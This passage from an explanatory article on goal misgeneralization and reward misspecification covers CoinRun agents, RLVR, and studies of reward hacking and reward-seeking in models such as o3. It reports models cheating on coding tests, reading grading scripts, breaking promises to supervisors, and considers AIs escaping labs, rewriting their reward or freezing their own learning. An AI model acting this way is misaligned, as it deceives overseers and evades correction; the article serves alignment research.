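Every method still began to fail when the share of distinguishing levels fell too low, although the strongest combination failed only when the share was zero. Mapping individual mouse agents' performance by cheese position showed that some missed the cheese in certain places. The worst result was in the keys-and-chests game. Its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and only 3 chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return there by luck. When it doesn't, the highest return it has achieved is far below the true maximum, so its estimated regret is small and the adversary is unlikely to select the level.

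Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that exact regret is in general infeasible to compute, because it requires the optimal policy for each level, which training is trying to find. They also show that replay methods fail in larger environments, where random sampling rarely generates challenging levels. In one of their examples, only a small fraction of random mazes require the agent to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal.

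Their alternative generates each part of a level only when the agent observes it, so the generator gets quicker feedback on its choices. They also use a new estimate of regret to find levels where the agent does worse than it predicted. They take the highest total reward the agent predicted at any point in a run and subtract what it went on to get. This estimate outperformed the earlier ones in their experiments.

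Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, because overly optimistic predictions can make impossible levels look valuable. This rule could be a problem for goal misgeneralization. In the idealized corridor, an agent that always runs to the wall never touches a coin on the ledge. It predicts a reward at the wall that does not arrive, so the new estimate would mark the level as important. The rule would then discard the level, even though it is the one the agent needs. An agent that sometimes hit the coin by accident would avoid this problem.

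### Why a perfect value estimate might not help

Langosco and colleagues concluded from their *CoinRun* agent that an agent might learn the wrong goal even if both the reward and the critic, which estimates future reward, were right on every possible state.

The actor, which chooses the actions, kept going through the permeable wall instead of stopping where the critic's value estimate was highest. The paper describes the actor as having learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". An actor that can depart from its critic's estimates could also do so when those estimates are correct.

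The training rule shows how this can happen. After each step, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic predicted. In its simplest form the comparison is

advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the step, V(s) the critic's estimate before it and V(s′) the estimate after it. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

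In the corridor, the coin lies on square 5 and is worth 10 points. With γ = 0.9, a critic that is accurate for an agent running right gives square 4 a value of 10, square 3 a value of 9 and square 2 a value of 8.1. Stepping right from square 3 has an advantage of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, so the algorithm leaves the actor's preference unchanged. Stepping left has an advantage of 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71, so the algorithm makes it less likely. These numbers all come from training levels where the coin is beside the wall. A critic that was also accurate for coins on ledges would give the same numbers, and the actor would learn the same behaviour.

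*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that PPO, the algorithm Langosco and colleagues used, uses its critic only to compute advantages in states from recent exploration, so the critic does not need to generalize to unseen states. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic.

In this kind of algorithm, the critic estimates the return that the *current* policy will earn. If the agent runs to the wall, an accurate critic assigns zero to every square in a level with the coin on the ledge, so its estimates don't indicate that the coin is valuable. A critic would have to estimate the return of the *best* policy to assign higher values to squares near the coin.

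The argument that a better critic changes nothing assumes that the actor and critic are separate networks, but they often share the layers that turn an image into features. Training the critic on ledge levels would then change features that the actor also uses, which might make the actor attend to coins. This might not happen, because the actor and critic benefit from different features. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that separate actors and critics specialize in different information about the environment, and that separating them improved generalization compared with shared layers.

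Some agents do use their value estimates after training, choosing whichever action has the highest estimate. If those estimates correctly gave the best possible return for each action in every state, the agent would always act optimally and the failure could not occur. But the agent learns its estimates from the states it visits, so in a level unlike any in training, it is extrapolating from the same ambiguous evidence.

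## Can correct feedback on every answer still teach a language model the wrong aim?

In the game experiments, an agent with the wrong goal loses points once the coin is no longer at the wall. But some wrong aims may never lower a language model's score in training. Suppose a model writes whatever it expects its *grader* (the person or program that scores its answers) to approve. If the grader approves exactly the answers that the designers want, this model scores the same as one that tries to help the user. Adding more questions doesn't distinguish the two models, because a grader scores those answers too.

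### Scoring an answer and scoring the reasons for it

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the final answer, for instance by running tests on the model's code or comparing a number with the known solution. The reasoning usually gets no score of its own, but training changes it all the same. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the answer, the probability that the model writes the whole response is

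π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

The simplest reinforcement learning rule changes the weights in proportion to

r(y) × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z)]

where ∇ marks the change in the weights that most increases the quantity after it. The reward r(y) depends only on the answer, yet it multiplies both terms. A correct answer therefore makes the reasoning before it more likely, whatever that reasoning contained.

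Suppose a model writes the same working program twice, once after thinking about what the user needs and once after thinking about what the tests will check. Both responses earn the same reward, which is correct on the training data but doesn't depend on the model's reasons. Wanting reward is also not the only aim that would fit this training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that several related motives are at least about as plausible.

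If two kinds of reasoning succeed equally often, the scores don't favour either. If one succeeds more often, it spreads, even when every score is right. Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 10% of its responses, and that these responses are correct 80% of the time and the others 60%. If training makes each kind of response more common in proportion to its average reward, the new share is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 12.9%

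After ten such rounds, with the same success rates, it would be about 66%. Only correct answers earned anything. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, splits a change like this into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(w, m) / w̄ + transmission

Here w is the reward, w̄ is its average, and m is the trait, which is 1 if the response mentions the tests and 0 if not. The first part is selection. In the example, the covariance of w and m is 0.018, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.62 gives the rise of 2.9 percentage points. The second part, transmission, covers any change that training causes in how strongly a given response shows the trait.

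*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a model learning grade-school maths problems with checkable answers. The traits were three features of the network's internal activity, of which one initially correlated positively with reward, one negatively and one hardly at all. To remove the transmission part, the researchers measured the traits at layer 12 and let training change only the later layers. The direction in which selection moved a trait matched its initial correlation with reward, though the size and course of the change varied. The experiment shows how correct marks for arithmetic can change features that nobody marked, but it doesn't show that the result is dangerous, because nobody had picked these features as harmful. To call this misspecification, a critic would have to say that the designers should also have scored the network's internal activity.

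### Training only on honest answers

In the corridor and the coin game, the wrong goal did as well in training as the right one. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found something odder, a tendency that grew although it earned nothing. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems together with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to *special-case* its program, which means writing in the wrong result for that one input.
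2. They added a system prompt, a standing instruction, that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. It did so in 28% of its responses.
3. They sampled ten responses per problem to find ones that did not cheat, removed any remaining cheats with the help of a second language model, and inspected the data by hand. This left 146 examples.
4. They fine-tuned the model on these examples. In the main condition they first removed the prompt that had encouraged cheating, a step they call *re-contextualization*.
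5. They tested the model on new problems of exactly the same kind.

| Training examples | Prompt that encouraged cheating | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers only | Kept | Less than before training |
| Honest answers only | Removed | Significantly more than before training |
| Cheating answers only | Kept | Slightly more than in the row above |
| Cheating answers only | Removed | Most of all |

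One commenter suspected that the filter had removed the problems that were easy to cheat on, leaving only those where the model talks about cheating but has no good way to do it. Sampling ten responses makes this less likely, because even if the model cheats on a problem 90% of the time, the chance of at least one honest response in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Another commenter doubted that the labels were perfect, since a language model had helped assign them. Azarbal replied that the manual check had found two or three cheats that the judge had missed, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge.

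The most likely cause is the reasoning that came with the honest answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning texts, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one problem, the model had to return the smallest of three numbers, and one test wrongly gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get round the faulty test, then wrote an ordinary minimum function. The filter correctly accepted the answer. Fine-tuning then taught the model to produce the whole response, including the idea of getting round the test, even without the prompt that had suggested that idea.

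Azarbal and colleagues also considered *subliminal learning* as an explanation, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. This works best when both models start from the same weights, so they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses. GPT-4o then cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more when trained without the original prompt than with it. Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest. The experiment did not test training on the programs alone, without any reasoning, which Azarbal agreed would be a useful control.

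The "perfect labels" in the title applied only to the programs, and they were correct for the training data. But the fine-tuning also taught the model to imitate the reasoning, which nobody had labelled. A critic can fairly say that the training target included text the designers did not want, which was a specification error in part of the output.

Azarbal and colleagues point out in a footnote that the failure doesn't fit the definition of goal misgeneralization either, because the training and test problems came from the same distribution. Since the retrained model cheated more on the test problems, it would presumably have cheated more on the training problems too, and the filter would have rejected those answers. In Wentworth's terms, the search went wrong, because the labels judged responses the model had given under a different prompt, and the retrained model never received a low score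 for cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, scores the model's current attempts. One commenter guessed that with much longer training on honest examples, the cheating would eventually fall below its original rate.

Alex Turner, who mentored the project and had suggested that perfect labels might still go wrong, saw the result as evidence that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it. Oliver Daniels objected that researchers had long worried about policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Another commenter answered that the older worry is about a wrong goal that leads to the reward, whereas here considering a cheat did nothing to earn reward and the model learned it as a reflex. A third commenter pointed out that training can make a written line of reasoning more likely without strengthening the computation behind it. Training changes the weights in whichever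 direction most easily makes the same words more likely, which might strengthen a different computation. The experiment tests only the claim about written reasoning.

Azarbal and colleagues say their mechanism is "almost certainly not" why leading models cheat today. They worry that other training procedures could make a model think more about cheating, however well the grader detects it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that a reward function evaluates only the motives that appear while the model explores. In the coding experiment, the prompt determined which motives appeared, and the labels were then used to select among the results.

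### Traits that survive a filter

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, tested filtering on a much larger system, a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from a "teacher" model's sample responses and had not gone through reinforcement learning. It showed three traits that other models did not: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Here too, removing sample responses with undesirable properties often worked surprisingly poorly.

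For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with a different teacher's removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. This suggests that the original teacher's responses in general carried these traits, and that good responses from another teacher counteracted them. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher, perhaps because the prompts did not fully specify that behaviour.

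The filtered data were less clearly correct than the data in the coding experiment. Engels and Nanda discuss seven explanations. The first is that some responses contain very mild versions of the trait, which a filter misses. If so, some of the labels were wrong, which is misspecification on a small scale. Another is subliminal learning, in which case every response could be harmless when read by itself.

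Azarbal has since described the same technique in reverse, in which the model generates responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and is then reinforced for them under a prompt that tolerates it. In both versions, the model learns from how the response relates to the prompt as well as from the response.

### What o3 learned to follow

We can tell whether a model follows its grader or its designers only when the two disagree, which never happens if the grader is right about every answer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created a disagreement by changing what the model believed about the grader. They studied checkpoints (intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

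They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. To change that belief, they fine-tuned the model on invented documents such as academic papers, news articles and company memos. The documents described what a party rewards or prefers, with about 4,600 documents for each preference. They avoided describing how AI models behave, because the model might have copied that behaviour without seeking reward.

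Telling the model only about the grader turned out to be ambiguous. If a model reads that graders like list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and starts writing them, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. So Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each checkpoint. One learned that the grader prefers a feature f and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

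gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the other party prefers it

In this comparison, the model would use comprehensions more often only if it sided with the grader. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run, though more in some evaluations than in others. Gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and EU law, stayed comparatively flat.

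The researchers then tried a preference with moral weight. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but later needs that tool to finish the task. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each figure comes from about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Factor by which the odds differ |
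|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column divides the odds of a broken promise in the first case (0.87 / 0.13 ≈ 6.7 for the late checkpoint) by the odds in the second (0.09 / 0.91 ≈ 0.10). The late checkpoint often acknowledged the choice in its written reasoning. A second test, in which the model faces consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

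As a side effect, fine-tuning on either set of documents cut the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because the discussion of honesty made it more prominent. The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before the fine-tuning. Training it on the documents describing a grader that rewards honesty cut this to 9%, so its honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would score well.

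Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known aims. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. They also measured a gpt-oss-120b copy that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap on list comprehensions averaged 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5.

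The trend in o3 may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, and o3 probably had a very different amount and mixture of reinforcement learning. Still, the result counts against the idea that verifiable rewards always push a model towards its grader.

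### Was o3's reward correct?

o3's reward was correct on the training data only if the graders gave every answer the intended score, which is doubtful. Højmark and colleagues note that cheating is common in companies' reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and in their tests both early and late checkpoints sometimes looked for the grading script and read it. If answers found this way received full marks during training, some of the reward was wrong, and the model had a clear incentive to study its grader.

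Even a complete record of the training run would not show which answers were truly correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a monitor that sees everything the run produces, including the questions, responses, scores, probabilities and gradients. The researchers hold the questions, grader, starting weights and algorithm fixed and vary only which answers were truly correct. Every assignment compatible with the grader's scores leaves the same record, so only a check from outside the run can tell them apart. The idealized corridor had a similar ambiguity, because two reward functions gave the same scores. The researchers also show that a rising reward can hide a growing share of cheats.

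A language model can also receive wrong scores when every original label is correct. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes designers who have a perfect reward signal that costs too much to use for every answer. They train a reward model on that signal, the reward model makes mistakes on unfamiliar cases, and the language model exploits those mistakes. This is misspecification on the training data, because the language model was trained on the wrong scores.

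The promise-breaking test raises another difficulty, because a grader that runs a program and finds that it works scores the program correctly even if the model broke a promise to write it. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so a critic can say that honesty was never part of the specification they trained on, and that the late checkpoint's 87% shows an incomplete reward. The drop to 9% is harder for the critic to explain, because a model that had only learned "finish the task at all costs" should not respond much to the grader's view of honesty. The model learned its sensitivity to the grader separately, and scoring honesty would not necessarily have prevented it.

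In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, Højmark and colleagues write that "even if the grader were perfect", the model could go wrong where nobody grades it or where grading can no longer influence it. This is goal misgeneralization with a reward that is correct on the training data. It also limits the guarantee that holds when training includes every situation, because training with a reward by definition includes no ungraded situations. Designers can make a graded question look ungraded, but a model that can tell the difference never gets feedback on how it acts when it is really ungraded.

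If a correct reward must favor answers given for the right reasons, the o3 reward was wrong from the start to the extent that it reinforced good answers the model gave only to satisfy the grader. The same would be true of any reward based only on answers, however accurately it scored them.

### Why varied training may favour following the grader

Placing the coin at random during training corrected the coin agent's goal, because running to the wall no longer reliably earned the reward. But varied training may make a language model more likely to follow the grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for how traits spread in reinforcement learning. They tested it across several training pipelines. The framework measures how strongly different training pressures make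 a trait more common, so researchers can test arguments like this one quantitatively.

The hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely comes from *Physics of RL*, a precursor with a simpler model. In that model, each response either reasons about the reward or does not, and each kind has a success rate that improves with practice. Practice in one environment also helps in similar ones. Suppose training consists of 10,000 practice responses. If they are split across 10 environments, each gets 1,000, which may be enough to learn a separate trick for each. If they are split across 1,000 environments, each gets only 10, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can draw on all 10,000, to the extent that it transfers. In the simulations, even a habit that starts out very rare can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

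The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about the reward initially gives better scores on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also treats this reasoning and ordinary skills as unrelated, which its author considers probably quite unrealistic. A commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers widely and is not reward-seeking, and the same is true of working out what the user wants.

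If the grader scores every answer correctly, a model that follows the user well and one that follows the grader well get equal scores, so training favors neither. But if the grader scores 2% of answers wrongly and a model can predict which, the model can score up to 2 percentage points higher by following the grader than by following the user, and this advantage recurs in every environment where the grader errs. Even when every score is correct, a model that thinks about hidden tests may score higher because it checks its work more carefully. Its answers would then be better, so designers would not want to score them lower.

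## Does the answer change how such a failure should be fixed?

Engineers who find that an agent has learned the wrong goal can change its rewards, its training situations, its network, or what happens after deployment. If the dispute over "correct" rewards is about more than words, its outcome should affect which of these they change.

### What each diagnosis recommends

Rohin Shah's test is whether the feedback on the actual training data was good, which is useful partly because the answer suggests a fix. If programmers merged bad pull requests, they need a better way to judge them. If they judged every one correctly, they can train on more varied requests or change the network's inductive bias, for instance through its architecture. Asking what the reward would have been in other situations is less helpful, because correcting the reward only in situations that never come up in training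 doesn't change the network.

Suppose the designer of the idealized corridor wants the agent to fetch the coin but has mistakenly written the wall reward. There are four combinations to consider:

| Reward function | Coin's position in training | What the scores favour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for the wall | Always beside the wall | Neither goal |
| 10 points for the coin | Always beside the wall | Neither goal |
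| 10 points for the wall | Sometimes on the ledge | Running to the wall |
| 10 points for the coin | Sometimes on the ledge | Fetching the coin |

Correcting only the reward doesn't change the agent. Moving some coins without correcting the reward makes matters worse, because the agent then gets evidence for the wrong goal. The designer has to do both. A reward error outside the training situations is therefore harmless only until someone adds those situations to training, which is the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization. Engineers who vary the training levels, whether by hand or with the regret-based training in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, have good reason to check the reward on the new levels first.

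Agents that plan with the reward function after training, like Alice's robot, are an exception, because correcting a score changes what they do without retraining.

Shah finds the distinction more useful for planning than for classifying accidents. Developers might first decide what counts as good feedback, then build a process that gives it, and then search for new situations in which the system would act badly. The definition of good feedback determines how much work the later steps involve. For example, if good feedback must withhold reward from useful answers that a model gives to deceive people, the feedback process has to detect deception.

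### Classifying a failure by its cause

Richard Ngo's test, which treats blame as a matter of degree, also doesn't depend on unseen scores. Under this test, the inductive bias is to blame if even large changes to the training rewards would hardly have prevented the failure. Ngo suggests that techniques for tracing a model's output back to particular training examples might help measure how large the changes would have to be.

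In the original *CoinRun* experiment, the coin was always beside the end wall, so any reward for approaching the coin would also have rewarded approaching the end. No change to the scoring of those levels, such as raising the 10-point reward or adding points along the way, would have favoured the coin over the end. By Ngo's test, the inductive bias is therefore at fault.

However, the bias was not very strong, since putting the coin in a random place in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. If this counts as changing the training rewards, a small change was enough and, by that test, the rewards were at fault instead. The answer depends on whether we hold the levels fixed, the same choice that divided Ngo and Wentworth.

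Shah thinks sorting failures by their main cause is better than the other ways of sorting them, but hard to make precise because there is often no single cause. In the maze game with cheese on a dish, the wrong goal became less likely either when training included levels that distinguished it from the right one or when the agent was shown the dish's position less prominently. Neither the lack of such levels nor the prominence of the dish's position is more clearly the main cause. A language model may also have received some bad feedback and generalized badly from the rest, and there is no obvious number of bad scores at which the feedback becomes the main cause.

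Engineers can often fix such a failure without identifying its main cause. They need to know which changes would work and how much effort each would take, and in *CoinRun* moving a few coins took little effort. Ngo's question still helps them decide where to look first. Ngo expects wrong rewards to be the more likely cause when the new environment resembles training, and inductive bias when it is very different.

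### Does a reward have to state the goal?

Alex Turner doubts that "correct" is the right standard for a reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner considers a robot that is rewarded for putting trash in a can. The training algorithm uses the reward to strengthen the computations that led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. It doesn't give the robot a description of a desirable world. Turner points out that engineers could even overwrite the reward program between updates without affecting the network, as long as they restored it before the next update.

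On this view, a reward is a tool for shaping a network. Turner compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. This reward would fail most tests of correctness, because the trainer doesn't want half-lifted paws for their own sake, but it helps teach the right behaviour. The coin reward, by contrast, was correct in the training data and still produced the wrong goal.

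Turner also argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that designers shouldn't try to write a reward that is safe for a powerful agent to maximize. Unlike an agent that cares about diamonds, one that cares about getting high scores for making them has a reason to look for mistakes in the scoring.

This argument also complicates the advice to add more training situations, because an extra situation could make a good system worse. Turner imagines an AI that cares about people and is trained on a scenario in which someone outside the laboratory is dying. The AI leaves without permission in order to help, and the training procedure penalizes it for leaving. The penalty may weaken the concern that made it leave. Even if the designers were right to forbid leaving, the penalty would affect more than that one action.

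The most persuasive reply is that designers need a standard they can check, because nobody can yet predict reliably which goals a given series of rewards will produce in a large network. At least in simple tasks, designers can check whether each score matches what they want. Turner accepts much of this, agreeing that it is generally better to reward good behaviour than bad, and that a chess program should get a reward for winning. In Shah's comparison, the idea that training maximizes reward is like Newtonian mechanics, while the idea that training makes a series of small changes to a network is like quantum mechanics, more accurate but harder to reason with.

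Rewarding intermediate steps also risks teaching the learner to pursue those steps instead of the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. If the dog gets one treat for lifting its paws and five for standing, and in a minute it can either lift its paws ten times or stand once, it earns ten treats for lifting its paws and only five for standing. The trainer has to stop rewarding paw-lifting at some point, and asking which behaviour would earn the most treats helps them decide when.

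Evan Hubinger has since adopted a looser standard, in which the reward only has to describe the goal designers want the model to have. Turner tested this in a written dialogue, which Hubinger called a reasonable representation of his views. In it, a person rewards an agent whenever it reaches a gold coin at the end of a maze. The rewards fit "touch any metal disc" equally well, but this doesn't matter if the agent happens to learn to want gold coins. The Hubinger character agrees but expects that, in practice, designers would need more data to rule out silver coins. So the two would probably give the coin game's designers similar advice, even though they disagree about what a reward is.

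How much reward errors matter depends partly on whether models learn to pursue the reward itself. Turner predicted that reward would not usually become an agent's main goal, and has limited the claim to methods that update a policy directly without a learned model of the world. One critic objected that such a method could still produce a network that plans towards reward internally.

By 2025, language models were often exploiting flaws in their tests. In *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner replied that the original essay was not about specification gaming. A model can exploit a faulty test without valuing the score. One commenter doubted that OpenAI's o3 would seize control of its own reward signal, but thought models were increasingly trying to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended. The commenter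 argued that if that trend continues, reinforcement learning could be unsafe for much the same reasons as if reward were the models' goal.

OpenAI and Apollo Research's tests of o3 give the objection some weight. The late version's honesty varied greatly with what it believed the grader rewarded, so a grader's mistake could change how such a model behaves, even in situations where it has not yet been scored. For models like this, whether the reward is correct outside the training data matters more than it did for the coin agent.

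### When learned values depart from the reward

Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design* (2025), considers a future AI that makes plans and chooses among them using a learned value function, which estimates how good each plan would be. This function is like the critic in *CoinRun*, except that the agent consults it every time it acts. Training brings the value function close to the reward function in familiar situations, but the two can differ in unfamiliar ones, which an agent that invents new plans will often encounter.

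Suppose the agent estimates a new plan at 8 points and its usual plan at 5, so it chooses the new one. The reward function is correct and gives the result −100. If the learning algorithm moves the estimate halfway towards the result, the new estimate is

8 + 0.5 × (−100 − 8) = −46

After the correction, the agent will not choose that plan again. This is soon enough if the plan broke a cup, but too late if the agent has already copied itself out of the laboratory or rewritten its own reward function.

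Byrnes illustrates this with people who avoid an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people also take disulfiram or naltrexone to make alcohol or opioids less appealing, which in effect changes their own reward function to suit their values. We approve because we share the person's point of view, but a programmer would have good reason to worry if an AI did the same to its reward function.

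In Byrnes's account, the diagnosis also matters because more training usually brings the value function closer to the reward function. This helps if the reward is right, as in Tree Gridworld, where the agent eventually stopped destroying its forests. But if the reward has errors, a closer fit teaches the agent to exploit them. Byrnes's example is an AI that learns to get positive feedback from people by kidnapping their families.

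Engineers who are unsure whether the reward is right therefore don't know whether to continue training or stop. Byrnes thinks that switching off learning after a fixed time is too crude, but that more selective limits might help. However, limiting training leaves more to chance, since the agent's values would depend more on the order of its early experiences and on how it extends familiar concepts to new cases. Byrnes offers no solution to this dilemma.

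### Training that continues in deployment

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) describes conditions under which correct feedback would be enough. A situation is *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Developers then don't have to anticipate unusual situations, because they can train on them as they occur.

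To make this precise, let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the system gives output y at step t and makes only aligned decisions afterwards. Let yₜ be its actual output and yₜ* the output of an aligned system. Since Uₜ(yₜ) already assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, it equals Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*). Adding up the losses at each of T steps therefore cancels all the intermediate terms:

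Σₜ [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)] = U₁(y₁*) − U_T(y_T)

The right-hand side is the total loss from using this system instead of an aligned one. So the total is a sum of losses on individual decisions, which training can reduce as the decisions arise. Christiano aims to keep the total within a constant multiple of ρk√T, where ρ is the most that a single output can matter and k is the delay, in steps, before the system learns from it.

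If ρ is 1, k is 10 and the constant is 1, the limit is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision, so the average loss from learning by mistakes shrinks. Theory guarantees such a limit for standard training only when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), and the loss functions of neural networks are not. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them in practice. The argument also assumes a perfect objective, which nobody has, partly because some decisions have consequences that take years to appear.

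Under these conditions, a wrong goal learned from correct feedback is a temporary problem. A coin agent that keeps learning on levels with misplaced coins will learn that points come from coins rather than walls, as long as it sometimes touches a coin. Wrong feedback causes a lasting problem, because retraining on it reinforces the mistake. Low stakes don't guarantee safety, though. Christiano warns that if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could get worse through thousands of small changes, none of which looks serious.

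This protection fails when harm is irreversible. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake, and the limit no longer rules out complete loss. For example, in the version of Tree Gridworld where an empty grid stayed empty, correct rewards could not help the agent after it cut down the last tree. Christiano's definition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their training or take control from people. Turner notes that a capable enough AI that did not want to change could secretly set its learning rate to zero.

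Ngo therefore extends the classification by cause to systems that keep learning. If better feedback during deployment could have changed the system's goals before a catastrophe, the feedback was at fault. If the goals would have persisted through many corrections, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in earlier training or inductive bias. The number of updates needed might be ten or a hundred thousand, and Ngo doesn't set a cutoff. A penalty might also teach an advanced system which misbehaviour people notice without changing its goal.

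### Asking an expert

When a mistake could be irreversible, an agent can ask someone before acting. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why learning by trial and error isn't enough. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can't tell them apart without trying one, and it can never recover from a bad choice.

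Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. It also assumes that what it learned in one state applies to similar states, but less reliably the less similar they are. Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor, while its average loss per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help fall towards zero. This holds even when some errors are irreversible and the agent never sees the same state twice.

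Learning can be extremely slow, though. The bound on total loss grows roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the bound on average loss takes about 16 times as many steps if n is 1, and about 4 million times as many if n is 10.

The agent also has to recognize an unfamiliar state. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *CoinRun* in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level and an expert agent with the coin in random places. On 1,000 levels with misplaced coins, the first agent could ask the expert to choose its next action. In one set of tests, it asked whenever it was less sure of its choice than it had usually been in training. It got the coin more often than without help, even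 when it rarely asked.

However, the agent usually asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and hardly ever when it reached the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, a separate network that flags inputs unlike those in training. The detector worked better on the agent's internal representation of the image than on the image itself. But asking at random times did about as well as using the detector and clearly better than asking when unsure, probably because random asking got the agent help before it had gone too far.

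To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers trained two more policies on the test levels to choose when the expert should act. The first, which received the game image, called on the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The second received only the original agent's internal representation. It called on the expert more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), mostly near ledges. Both did much better than the other methods, but the second apparently did so without using the coin's position.

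Trinh and colleagues suspect that the original agent doesn't represent the coin internally, because it never needed to notice the coin in training. If so, the training that taught the wrong goal also left the agent without the information it would need to know when to ask. This may not be true of every such agent. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied was trained with the cheese in slightly varied positions, and parts of it did track the cheese.

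Asking for help leaves the reward unchanged, but the agent still has to get the missing information from another source, in this case an expert trained on varied levels with the same reward. Asking for help may not work if the training feedback itself was wrong, because the agent may then misbehave in familiar situations, where it has no reason to ask.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same four researchers, compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help on 19 game and robot tasks. The agents could not practise with the expert before the test, so the researchers rehearsed the choice of method by having a deliberately undertrained agent ask the normal one for help. Methods chosen with this rehearsal did best on 14 of the 19 tasks, but no single method was best on more than three, and asking at random again did surprisingly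 well. On 10 tasks, policies that had practised with the expert in the test environment did substantially better than the best of these methods. Many of the test tasks were harder versions of the training tasks, such as more difficult *CoinRun* levels, so these results may apply more to agents that lack skill than to agents with the wrong goal.
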